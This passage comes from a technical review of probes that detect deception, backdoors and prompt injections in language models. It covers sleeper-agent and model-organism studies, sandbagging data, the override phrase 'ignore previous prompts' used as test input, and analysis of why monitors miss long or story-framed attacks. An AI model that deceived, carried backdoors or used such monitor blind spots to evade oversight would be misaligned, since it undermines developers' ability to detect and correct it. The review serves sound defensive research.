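A probe that only recognises the instruction would have an AUROC of 1.0, because the labels follow the instruction. Between 29% and 41% of the answers in Kumar's deceptive examples were correct, so a perfect detector of false answers would have scored only about 0.80 to 0.86, well below Kumar's probe. When the labels come from the instruction, the probe with the highest AUROC can therefore be the worst lie detector.

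Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but incomplete. Looking for statements the model knows are false is easier than looking for deceptive intent, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. Training a belief into a model doesn't guarantee that the model holds it. Deception in ordinary use is more realistic but harder to label. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that detectors trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones, but nobody can check this without labelled examples of strategic lies.

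Their argument is strongest against claims about strategic deception. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid much of the problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant says. They sampled five answers to each question from the assistant and kept the questions it got right. This gives clear labels, but it also counts false statements made in role-play as lies. The definition suits a monitor meant to protect users from false claims, but it would cause false alarms in one meant to find models that scheme against their developers.

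#### Beliefs checked in the chain of thought

Cooney and colleagues tried to obtain better labels by training 13 model organisms, models with a deliberately instilled bad behaviour. One type believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it used the feminine form "allée". The researchers kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief influenced tasks outside the training data, and found gender-dependent behaviour in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

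Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are partly circular. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a situation in which the belief shows, so they can only build test models whose lies are detectable in at least one situation. A judge model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected the examples using the same kind of evidence.

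Cooney and colleagues' did-you-lie probe fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on the model organisms, and its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75. When they produced the gender behaviour with a system prompt instead of training, the probe still reached 0.85, which suggests that the training made the lies harder to detect. Their version of Goldowsky-Dill's probe also had an AUROC of 0.75 on the model organisms, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52. The equal AUROCs suggest that a poorly placed threshold accounts for much of the gap in balanced accuracy.

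### Probes matched to one kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues respond to these failures by giving up on a universal detector. They trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested them on ten datasets of on-policy responses. The original instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the single best pair, chosen on validation data, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 kinds separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

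The last figure overestimates performance in use, because the probe was chosen using the test labels. Natarajan and colleagues present it as a ceiling. To check whether luck explains it, they split each dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The advantage of particular probes on particular datasets is therefore partly real, but an operator without labelled examples would still have to guess which probe to use.

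A second check addresses this by fixing the kind of deception in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds, and the matching probe beat the original probe on 12 datasets. It ranked among the top three probes on eight, compared with three expected by chance. But they created these datasets by prompting the model either to deceive in the relevant way or not to. Although the wording differed from the training prompts, the instructions still corresponded to the labels, so a probe could succeed by recognising similar instructions.

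The clearest gain was on the part of MASK about known facts, where the original pair scored 0.374 and the pair for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, a Boeing spokesperson is asked about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while one trained on overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe reacts when an answer goes against what the role calls for. The failures under the shared persona prompt fit this explanation.

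They interpret the importance of the instruction pair as a sign that the probes detect intent. But the pair would matter just as much if the probes detected instructions, because changing it changes what the labels mean. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain something that separates the classes. Those probes were trained and tested on the same sources, so it remains unclear whether they detect deception or a cue specific to the dataset.

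Matching a probe to a specific threat is sensible when an operator already knows the threat, such as a model hiding its capabilities. Covering every kind of deception with its own probe raises the number of false alarms. If 16 probes each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, about 15% of honest responses will trigger at least one of them. Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.06% for each probe.

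Matched probes could also use the training method of von Klinski and colleagues. To train a concealment probe, an experimenter would pair each instruction, to conceal or to be open, with both concealing and open answers. The instruction would then no longer predict the label, so the probe would have to rely on what the model does with the instruction.

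## What public benchmarks add

When two research groups test their probes on different data, a gap between their scores can come from the probe, the model or the test set. A public benchmark gives everyone the same items, labels and split, which rules out the test set as an explanation.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.755 for an attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations labelled by stakes. McKenzie and colleagues had reported about 0.96 on the same set with Llama-3.3-70B. The paper gives the smaller model as the most likely reason for the gap, but size alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.2, because McKenzie and colleagues' own probes did almost as well on the 8B model as on the 70B model. The paper's probe was also trained on only part of their data and ignored the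 chat template's tokens, and either choice may have contributed to the gap.

A benchmark can have shortcuts and wrong labels of its own, though, and then everyone who uses it gets the same errors.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on several kinds of lie told by open-weight models. The benchmark sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four of its datasets.

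| Dataset | Situation | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt tells the model to convince the user of something about itself, such as that it is human | A claim that contradicts the model's belief about itself |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning taught the model the user's gender and to keep it secret | Denying that it knows the gender |
| Harmful choice | A multiple-choice question on biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context | Choosing an answer that contradicts the model's earlier one |
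| Denied knowledge | A question about whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | Denying knowledge it has shown before |

According to Cooney and colleagues, the models fine-tuned to keep the gender secret are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Versions of the same four models do worse on yes-or-no questions when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase.

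Earlier detectors did badly on the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy near chance in many settings, both for probes like Goldowsky-Dill's and for a method that asks the model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks at the probabilities of its answers. Moustafa and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.12 for a simple probe on denied knowledge in Llama 3.3 70B.

#### What richer probes gained

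Moustafa and colleagues tested whether a more flexible probe or a deeper layer would help. Their quadratic probe computes

s = w · x + xᵀWx + b

where the matrix W gives weights to products of pairs of coordinates. Truth2D first reduces the activation to two numbers, one meant to track truth and the other whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The follow-up probe reads the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and an inserted "No". The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 24B at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

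| Dataset | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Truth2D | Difference of means | Follow-up | Follow-up, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
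| Denied knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The richer probes improved little on logistic regression. Truth2D beat it by 0.05 on gender secrets at the deeper layer, but the quadratic probe did worse in five of eight comparisons. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe raised the AUROC for denied knowledge from 0.35 to 0.54, which is still about chance. SAE features didn't help there either, averaging 0.48 over the four datasets with logistic regression, compared with 0.50 for raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

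The last column of the table gives scores for probes trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other. Moustafa and colleagues treat these scores as a ceiling. The scores show that the two classes differ within each dataset, but both halves share the same cues. For example, every lie about the user's gender is a denial, so a probe may only need to recognise denials.

The scores on denied knowledge are far below chance. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler explanation is that the training lies mostly assert something, while a lie in this dataset denies knowing anything. A probe that associates lying with confident claims would then rank the denials as honest. A text-only baseline trained on the same data would help decide between these explanations.

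### TaskTracker

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, a public toolkit for detecting prompt injections, with over 500,000 examples and activations from six language models. Each example combines a user's task, such as a question, with a text the model needs for that task. In the poisoned examples, the text also contains an inserted instruction. The probe uses the difference between two activations,

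Δ = x(task and text) − x(task)

Both activations come from the last token of a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. A linear classifier on Δ had a test-set AUROC above 0.99 for all six models.

The test set differs from the training set in several ways.

| Part of the example | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | SQuAD, training split | SQuAD, development split; HotPotQA |
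| User's task | SQuAD questions or general tasks from SEP | SQuAD or HotPotQA questions, some with an added SEP task |
| Lead-in to the instruction | Phrases not typical of attacks | Attack phrases such as "ignore previous prompts" |
| Inserted instruction | SEP, Alpaca | BeaverTails, Do-Not-Answer, Code Alpaca, JailbreakBench |

This is a harder test than a random split because the probe never trained on jailbreaks or malicious instructions. But the training and test sets both contain SQuAD texts and SEP tasks, although HotPotQA and the test instructions appear only in the test set. Fomin's 18-dataset benchmark is stricter because it holds out whole datasets.

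A cue may also remain in the new sources, because only the poisoned texts contain foreign material in both the training and test data. A probe could respond to the extra length or the sudden change of topic. Abdelnabi and colleagues added the longer HotPotQA texts to rule out length as a cue. A fixed length cutoff fails on these texts, but inserting an instruction still makes any given text longer.

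Another of their experiments provides better evidence. The probe flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions occurring naturally in a text. The signal also became much weaker when the prompt told the model that the text contained instructions it should ignore. Clean texts with an inserted sentence that isn't an instruction would be a useful further control.

The labels record whether the text contains an inserted instruction, not whether the model followed it, so the AUROC of 0.99 is evidence that the probe detects injections. To show that it detects drift, one would need to compare injections the model obeys with injections it ignores.

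### Wrong labels, repeated tuning and pretraining

Dataset builders can remove a shortcut they foresee. *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, divided into 28 families. In five families, the model under study wrote the responses. The builders added responses from other sources to these families so that a probe couldn't use the origin of a response as a cue. This works only if both labels are about equally common among the model's own responses and the added ones.

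Wrong labels are harder to notice. Cooney and colleagues found label noise in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench. They also ran their test for a hidden belief about the user's gender on models from earlier work. The Liars' Bench model trained to believe that the user is male assumed a male user in 49% of cases, and an earlier model trained to believe that the user is female did so in 23%. If a model has no stable belief about the user's gender, denying the belief it was trained to hold isn't clearly a lie, and a detector that doesn't flag the denial may be right.

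Repeated use of a test set can inflate the best published score, just as picking the best layer by test score can. Suppose 50 groups each test a probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 on 100 lies and 100 honest responses. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 50 independent results would average about 0.87. Real probes tend to fail on the same items, so their results are not independent and the bias is smaller.

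If a probe is chosen using data from a benchmark dataset, its score on that dataset also no longer measures performance on an unseen source. Natarajan and colleagues chose their best overall deception probe using 50 responses from each of three of their ten evaluation datasets. They didn't test the probe on those responses, but the three datasets were no longer unseen sources. Cooney and colleagues separated tuning from testing more fully in their public Varied Deception benchmark. They tuned detectors on 20 system prompts and tested them on 128 others, with different questions.

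A benchmark's items may also have been in the model's pretraining data. This matters most for a probe if only one class was included. For example, a benchmark could combine AdvBench, which has been public since 2023, with newly written benign prompts. A probe could then score well by detecting which prompts the model was trained on. There seems to be no documented case of this in a probe benchmark. An experimenter can check for it by writing new items for both classes after the model's release and comparing the probe's scores on the new and original items.

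### Reporting results on a benchmark

*Probing and Steering* reports results separately for each dataset, with a bootstrap interval for the AUROC and the share of positives detected at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows some of its results on data unlike the training data.

| Test set | Probe | AUROC (95% interval) | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, Anthropic-HH | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.774 (0.76–0.79) | 5.1% |
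| High stakes, Anthropic-HH | Attention | 0.755 (0.74–0.77) | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy, maths | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 (0.86–0.90) | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy, maths | Attention | 0.861 (0.84–0.88) | 5.0% |
| Deception, AI Liar | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.974 (0.93–1.00) | Not available |
| Deception, Roleplaying | Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 0.706 (0.67–0.74) | 7.8% |

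On high-stakes conversations, the probe with the higher AUROC detects fewer cases at the strict threshold. On sycophancy, two similar AUROCs come with detection rates that differ by a factor of four. Each dataset also needs its own row. Pooling the two deception sets, for example, gives an AUROC of 0.722, which hides the near-perfect result on AI Liar because that set supplies only 54 of the 796 examples. Similarly, logistic regression averages 0.47 in Moustafa and colleagues' results, which looks like chance, but the individual scores range from 0.13 to 0.84.

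To compute a bootstrap interval, the experimenter draws test items with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, calculates the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each of the 27 scenarios in AI Liar has one honest and one deceptive version, so the experimenter should draw whole scenarios rather than single versions.

AI Liar has no detection rate in the table because it has too few honest examples (negatives). With n negatives, the measured false positive rate can only be a multiple of 1/n, so with 27 the smallest rate above zero is 3.7%. *Probing and Steering* therefore gives no detection rate for any set with fewer than 100 negatives.

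With exactly 100 negatives, a 1% false positive rate is possible, but the threshold depends on a single item. The experimenter accepts the highest-scoring negative as a false positive and places the threshold at the score of the next one. If the negatives are a random sample, the true false positive rate at that threshold has a 95% range of about 0.2% to 5.4%. With 1,000 negatives and the same 1% target, the range is about 0.5% to 1.8%. Monitors for rare events need even lower rates, and therefore more negatives.

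A detection rate at 1% false positives is usually measured with a threshold fitted to each test set, but a monitor uses one threshold for all its traffic. The experimenter should therefore also set one threshold on separate benign data and report its false positive and false negative rates on every dataset. Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of responses to Alpaca prompts.

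Reporting only the share of lies caught is not enough. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic regression caught 76% of the lies in the harmful-choice dataset at the deeper layer, with an AUROC of 0.31. If f is the false positive rate at that threshold, the ROC curve is at least 0.76 high from f to 1, so

0.31 ≥ 0.76 × (1 − f)

and f is at least 0.59. The probe must have flagged well over half of the honest responses.

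### Google DeepMind's tests for Gemini

Developers can test probes on private data that is closer to deployment than any public benchmark. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of their 3,175 training examples were short. Each of the nine test sets differed from the training data in some way.

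Four test sets are benign. They contain ordinary coding requests from a different Google product, harmless questions about security, harmless multi-turn conversations about security, and coding requests padded with code to an average of over 900,000 tokens. The other five contain short attacks, attacks hidden in long code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The table gives error rates in percent for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to classify each prompt.

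| Error | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms, long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69 | 9.98 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13 | 87.88 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.32 | 35.91 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Missed jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.40 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
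| Missed story attacks | 47.56 | 43.39 | 42.46 | 20.65 |
| Weighted total | 6.18 | 3.53 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

Prompt length causes the largest failures. The linear probe averages over all tokens, so a 100-token attack in a million tokens of code makes up only one ten-thousandth of the average. The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the surrounding code doesn't dilute the signal.

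Each probe has one threshold for all nine test sets. Kramár and colleagues chose it on validation data to minimise a weighted error. The published totals fit the formula

E = (50B + 2H + 5M) / 57

where B is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, H is the average on harmless security prompts, and M is the average share of attacks missed. Ordinary traffic thus supplies 88% of the weight, which is how the selected probe gets a total of 2.64% although it misses 42% of the story attacks.

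The team changed the weights once after early results, because a weight of 1 for missed attacks led to very high miss rates. They published both versions. With the earlier weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from first place to eighth, and the plain attention probe comes third despite missing 92% of the long attacks.

#### Random seeds and intervals

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed. For the plain attention probe, the test loss was 0.038 for the median seed, 0.035 for the chosen seed and 0.018 for the seed that did best on the test data, so reporting the best test result would have roughly halved the published loss.

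The intervals for probes show how much the result would vary with another 100 seeds, whereas those for language models show the uncertainty from a finite test set. The probe intervals therefore leave out noise from the test set, which can be large when the set is small. The false positive rates on multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set apparently has only 61 conversations, and one more false positive raises the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

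#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't rerun the main tests because the data include internal traffic and attack prompts labelled by experts, and the probes run on Gemini's activations. The team also used an unreleased version of Gemini without safety training to judge whether a jailbreak had worked.

Readers therefore have to rely on the paper's own account of its data checks. For example, the team found that 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks were built around requests that also occurred in the short training data, and removed them, leaving 436. The table of sample sizes still lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but nearly all the miss rates are consistent with a set of 231. The smaller set is probably the filtered one, though only someone with the data could confirm this.

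Kramár and colleagues repeated part of the work on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The plain attention probe tied for the best median AUROC on these datasets, at 0.975. The datasets have no shift between training and test data, so testing on them did not reveal that the same type of probe would miss 88% of long attacks on Gemini.

The public test also casts doubt on one of the private results. The team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work on the same datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to a training setup they had tuned for much larger probes. The linear probe in the Gemini tests may have had the same problem, which would exaggerate the advantage of the new designs, but nobody outside Google can retrain it to check.

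## What happened when others reran probe results

Unlike the Gemini probes, many published probes read open models and come with code and data, but direct replications are still rare. No separate team seems to have published a study in which it wrote its own code for a well-known safety probe, used the original model and data, and recovered the original score. The closest is Cooney and colleagues' correction of the detection rate reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Other teams have mostly changed the model, the texts or the competing methods, which tests how far a result extends rather than whether the original figure was right.

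### Repetition, reproduction and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes computing journals and conference papers, distinguishes three kinds of rerun.

| Term | Who does the work | Code and data |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The original team | The same |
| Reproduction | Another team | The original authors' |
| Replication | Another team | Developed independently |

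ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of the last two terms to match usage in other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which sets out the earlier version of the rules, results don't have to match exactly, but they should agree within a tolerance that suits the experiment, and any difference should leave the main claims intact. If a probe originally scored 0.993, a rerun at 0.985 would probably pass, while one at 0.60 would not.

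Under the same rules, a rerun with the authors' own material counts as weak evidence. It is especially weak for ruling out shortcuts in probes. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given set of activations and labels, so a rerun on the same data gives the same weights, including any weight on a shortcut. If Llorente-Saguer had left the full stops at the end of the AdvBench prompts, every team that reran the code could have obtained a near-perfect score from punctuation.

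A rerun becomes more informative when the experimenter changes something. The table shows what a matching score would rule out in each case.

| What changes | Explanation that a matching score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug or an undocumented step | Cues in the data |
| Random seed | A lucky split or starting point | Cues present in every split |
| Model | A peculiarity of one network | Cues in the text, which every model reads |
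| Layer and tokens | A lucky choice, perhaps made on the test data | Cues available throughout the network |
| Source of text | Cues specific to one dataset | Cues that both sources share |

A rerun score that differs from the original is harder to interpret if several things changed at once, so it is best to reproduce the original score first and then change one thing at a time. None of the teams below fully did this.

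### The defection probe on new backdoors

Barez and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper-agent probe, also called a defection probe, as an example of why probing remains valuable despite doubts about cause and effect. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it as a baseline for their own detector, which uses SAE features.

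They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the answers an aligned model would give and those a backdoored model would give. They then trained six kinds of backdoor into six open models. For each backdoor, the test set has the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger, so topic isn't correlated with the label. The table shows the rebuilt probe's AUROCs.

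| Effect of the trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys harmful requests | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.702 |
| Model refuses harmless requests | 0.309 | 0.365 | 0.849 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Password unlocks normal answers | 0.106 | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.461 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
| Model prints a fixed threat | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.715 |
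| Country name brings unsafe advice | 0.611 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.752 |
| Model misjudges sentiment | 0.256 | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.544 |
| Average | 0.396 | 0.566 | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.672 |

Unlike the other rows, the password row should show scores below 0.5. The password makes the model behave normally, so a probe for bad behaviour should rank prompts with the password lower. The score was clearly below 0.5 only on Llama. Subtracting that score from 1 would raise Llama's average from 0.396 to about 0.53.

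The sign of the probe is also unclear, because the published formula points towards the aligned answers, while the tests treat prompts with the trigger as the positive class. But even if one chose the sign separately for each of the 36 tests, the highest AUROC would be only 0.894.

The two studies used different models, backdoors and questions, so comparing them can't show what caused the drop. Anthropic had warned that its backdoor training might have caused the unusually clean separation. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their backdoors in a single pass that adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have produced a weaker signal. Running the original question pair on the new models would show whether the 50 new questions caused the drop.

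The comparison with the new detector is also somewhat unfair to the probe. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two classifiers on the SAE features, a random forest and a support vector machine. For each model, the average in their main table matches whichever classifier did better on the test prompts. This creates the same selection bias as picking the best layer by test score. The defection probe's score did not benefit from such a choice, yet on Qwen3-32B its average of 0.672 was still slightly above the SAE classifier's 0.662.

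A direction can push a model towards a behaviour without reliably detecting it. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the direction to the activations on clean prompts, the models showed the backdoor behaviour at least 99% of the time for the country backdoor and for two versions of the sentiment backdoor. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger was much less effective, reducing the attack's success by 44% at best.

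Mahmoud and colleagues, who are independent of Anthropic, did not reproduce Anthropic's 0.993. They didn't test Anthropic's models, so the original number still stands for those models. Their results do contradict the broader hope that a few general questions would yield a detector for any backdoor.

Manson (2025) also presents *Curved Inference II* as an extension of the sleeper-agent research, but it isn't a rerun. Manson measured how sharply activations change direction as they pass through two small models, and did not train probes or insert backdoors. Manson predicts that linear probes would probably fail on the paper's prompts, but this remains untested.

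### Deception probes on honest text

Other teams can download Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes and apply them without retraining. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of them on Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on honest and deceptive instructions and the other on role-play. They wrote tasks in which the model says something false, or repeats a character's lie, without trying to deceive anyone. They counted every response as honest, so any response a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

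| Harmless task | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Completing a fact sarcastically | 87–100% |
| Playing "wrong answers only" | 87–100% |
| Reciting a character's lie in a rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Paraphrasing a character's lie | Below 36% |
| Translating a character's lie into Spanish | Below 36% |
| Answering as an alien visitor | Below 36% |
| Answering as a medieval peasant | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |

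Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than to an intent to deceive. The high rates support this, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes might detect topics related to deception. The low rates are less informative. In the published example of the alien, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probe had no falsehood to flag.

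The contrast between reciting a lie and translating one is more interesting because the prompt supplies the lie in both cases. When reciting, the model speaks as the character, and the system prompt in the published example calls the line a "fabricated excuse". When translating, it speaks as a professional. But the published translation also ends with an honest comment about its tone, and the published paraphrase has similar comments before and after the lie. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole response, so these comments may have diluted the signal even if it was just as strong at the lie itself. Scoring only the tokens of the lie would show whether the comments explain the difference.

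The averaging also differs from the instruction probe's training, which excluded the last five tokens of each statement. This mismatch may have affected the probe's false positive rates. AUROC can't be computed because the tests contain only honest responses. Lies meant to deceive might still score higher than sarcasm, and if so, a higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms.

The team, from ETH Zurich, is independent of the original one. Its experiment included no deceptive responses, so it could not reproduce the original AUROCs. It therefore does not challenge the claim that the probes can rank responses in the original scenarios, but the claim that they detect deceptive intent did not hold up. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes and note that results may differ with other probes, training data or models.

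### How averaging over tokens changes the result

For a linear probe, averaging the activations of a response with T tokens gives the same score as averaging the scores of the individual tokens:

w · ((x₁ + … + x_T) / T) + b = ((w · x₁ + b) + … + (w · x_T + b)) / T

Averaging gives each token the same influence, so a long explanation can outweigh a short answer. Suppose a response has 96 reasoning tokens that each score −1, followed by four answer tokens that each score 5. The average over the whole response is (−96 + 20) / 100 = −0.76, so the probe would classify the response as honest. The average over just the answer tokens is 5, which would change the classification to deceptive.

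Two small studies by a single author, posted on an online forum, suggest that this choice matters in practice. The author first recalculated nine AUROCs from the scores Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released, and all nine matched the published figures exactly. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the probe, because the author didn't run the 70B model.

#### Transfer between datasets

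In the first study, the author trained new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three of the original datasets, which cover role-play, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The probes averaged the activations over the whole response. Their mean AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a dataset the probe was not trained on, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

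The author's pipeline narrowly failed a check set in advance. The role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.9365 on held-out role-play, just below the required 0.94. The shortfall is too small to explain the transfer results.

A bigger limitation is that the original 70B model wrote all the responses. The small models only read them, so they were not themselves sandbagging. Their activations can show how they represent another model's deceptive text, but not whether the original probe detects deception in the model that produces it.

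The sandbagging data also contain a strong shortcut. Nearly all the deceptive responses are to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and nearly all the honest ones are to questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scoring responses only by the source of the question gives an AUROC of 0.946. This may be why a sandbagging probe scored at least 0.99 even on a model with 1 billion parameters. The shortcut could also explain the reversed rankings if a role-play probe happens to give questions about hazardous topics a low deception score.

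#### Whole response or last four tokens

The follow-up study tested whether the reversal depended on the tokens. The author trained one role-play probe on activations averaged over the whole response and another on activations averaged over the last four tokens. Both probes then scored two versions of 912 sandbagging responses. One version kept the original text, and the other replaced it with the fixed sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the chosen answer. The author chose this design using two other models and fixed it before running the main test on Llama-3.2-3B.

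| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, averaging only the last four tokens turned a strongly reversed ranking into one slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence then moved the two AUROCs in opposite directions, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The author later found that the code had split some training responses incorrectly. Correcting this changed the difference to 0.395.

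The reversed ranking therefore depends on the tokens used to train and test the probe, not only on how the model represents role-play and sandbagging. The experiment can't show which part of the text caused the reversal, because using the fixed sentence removed both the reasoning and the formatting and changed the length. Removing only the markup tags had made no meaningful difference in earlier tests.

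The fixed sentence doesn't express deception either. It is the same for both classes except for the answer, so anything that distinguishes the classes must come from the answer or from the earlier text, which also influences the activations at the last four tokens.

The main test covers one model. In the exploratory tests, the fixed sentence barely changed the AUROC on Gemma-2-9B when the probe averaged the whole response, so the size of the effect may differ in other model families. Neither study tested the original result for the 70B model. The two studies cast doubt on the idea that one direction for deception transfers between datasets regardless of how the experimenter reads the tokens. Anyone comparing deception probes needs to know which tokens each probe used in training and in testing, as well as its layer and AUROC.

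### SAE probes against stronger baselines

A rerun can also keep the same method but compare it with stronger alternatives. Several studies had reported that probes on SAE features work well, sometimes better than probes on raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. Their main results use Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

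For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data. It was compared with five methods that used raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher choosing among several probing methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. If SAE probes add something useful, the average test AUROC should be higher when they are included. They used this design because comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would have favoured the SAEs.

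Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered the average test score when training data was plentiful and balanced. The selection procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and an extra candidate can lower the test score when it wins on validation data by luck. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Randomly flipped labels make validation scores unreliable, so in that setting they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

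Two of their choices could have biased the comparison. They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which favours the baselines. But they chose which SAEs to use by average test AUROC over all the tasks, which favours the SAE probes. Despite that advantage, the SAE probes did not beat the baselines, though they might have done better at a different layer.

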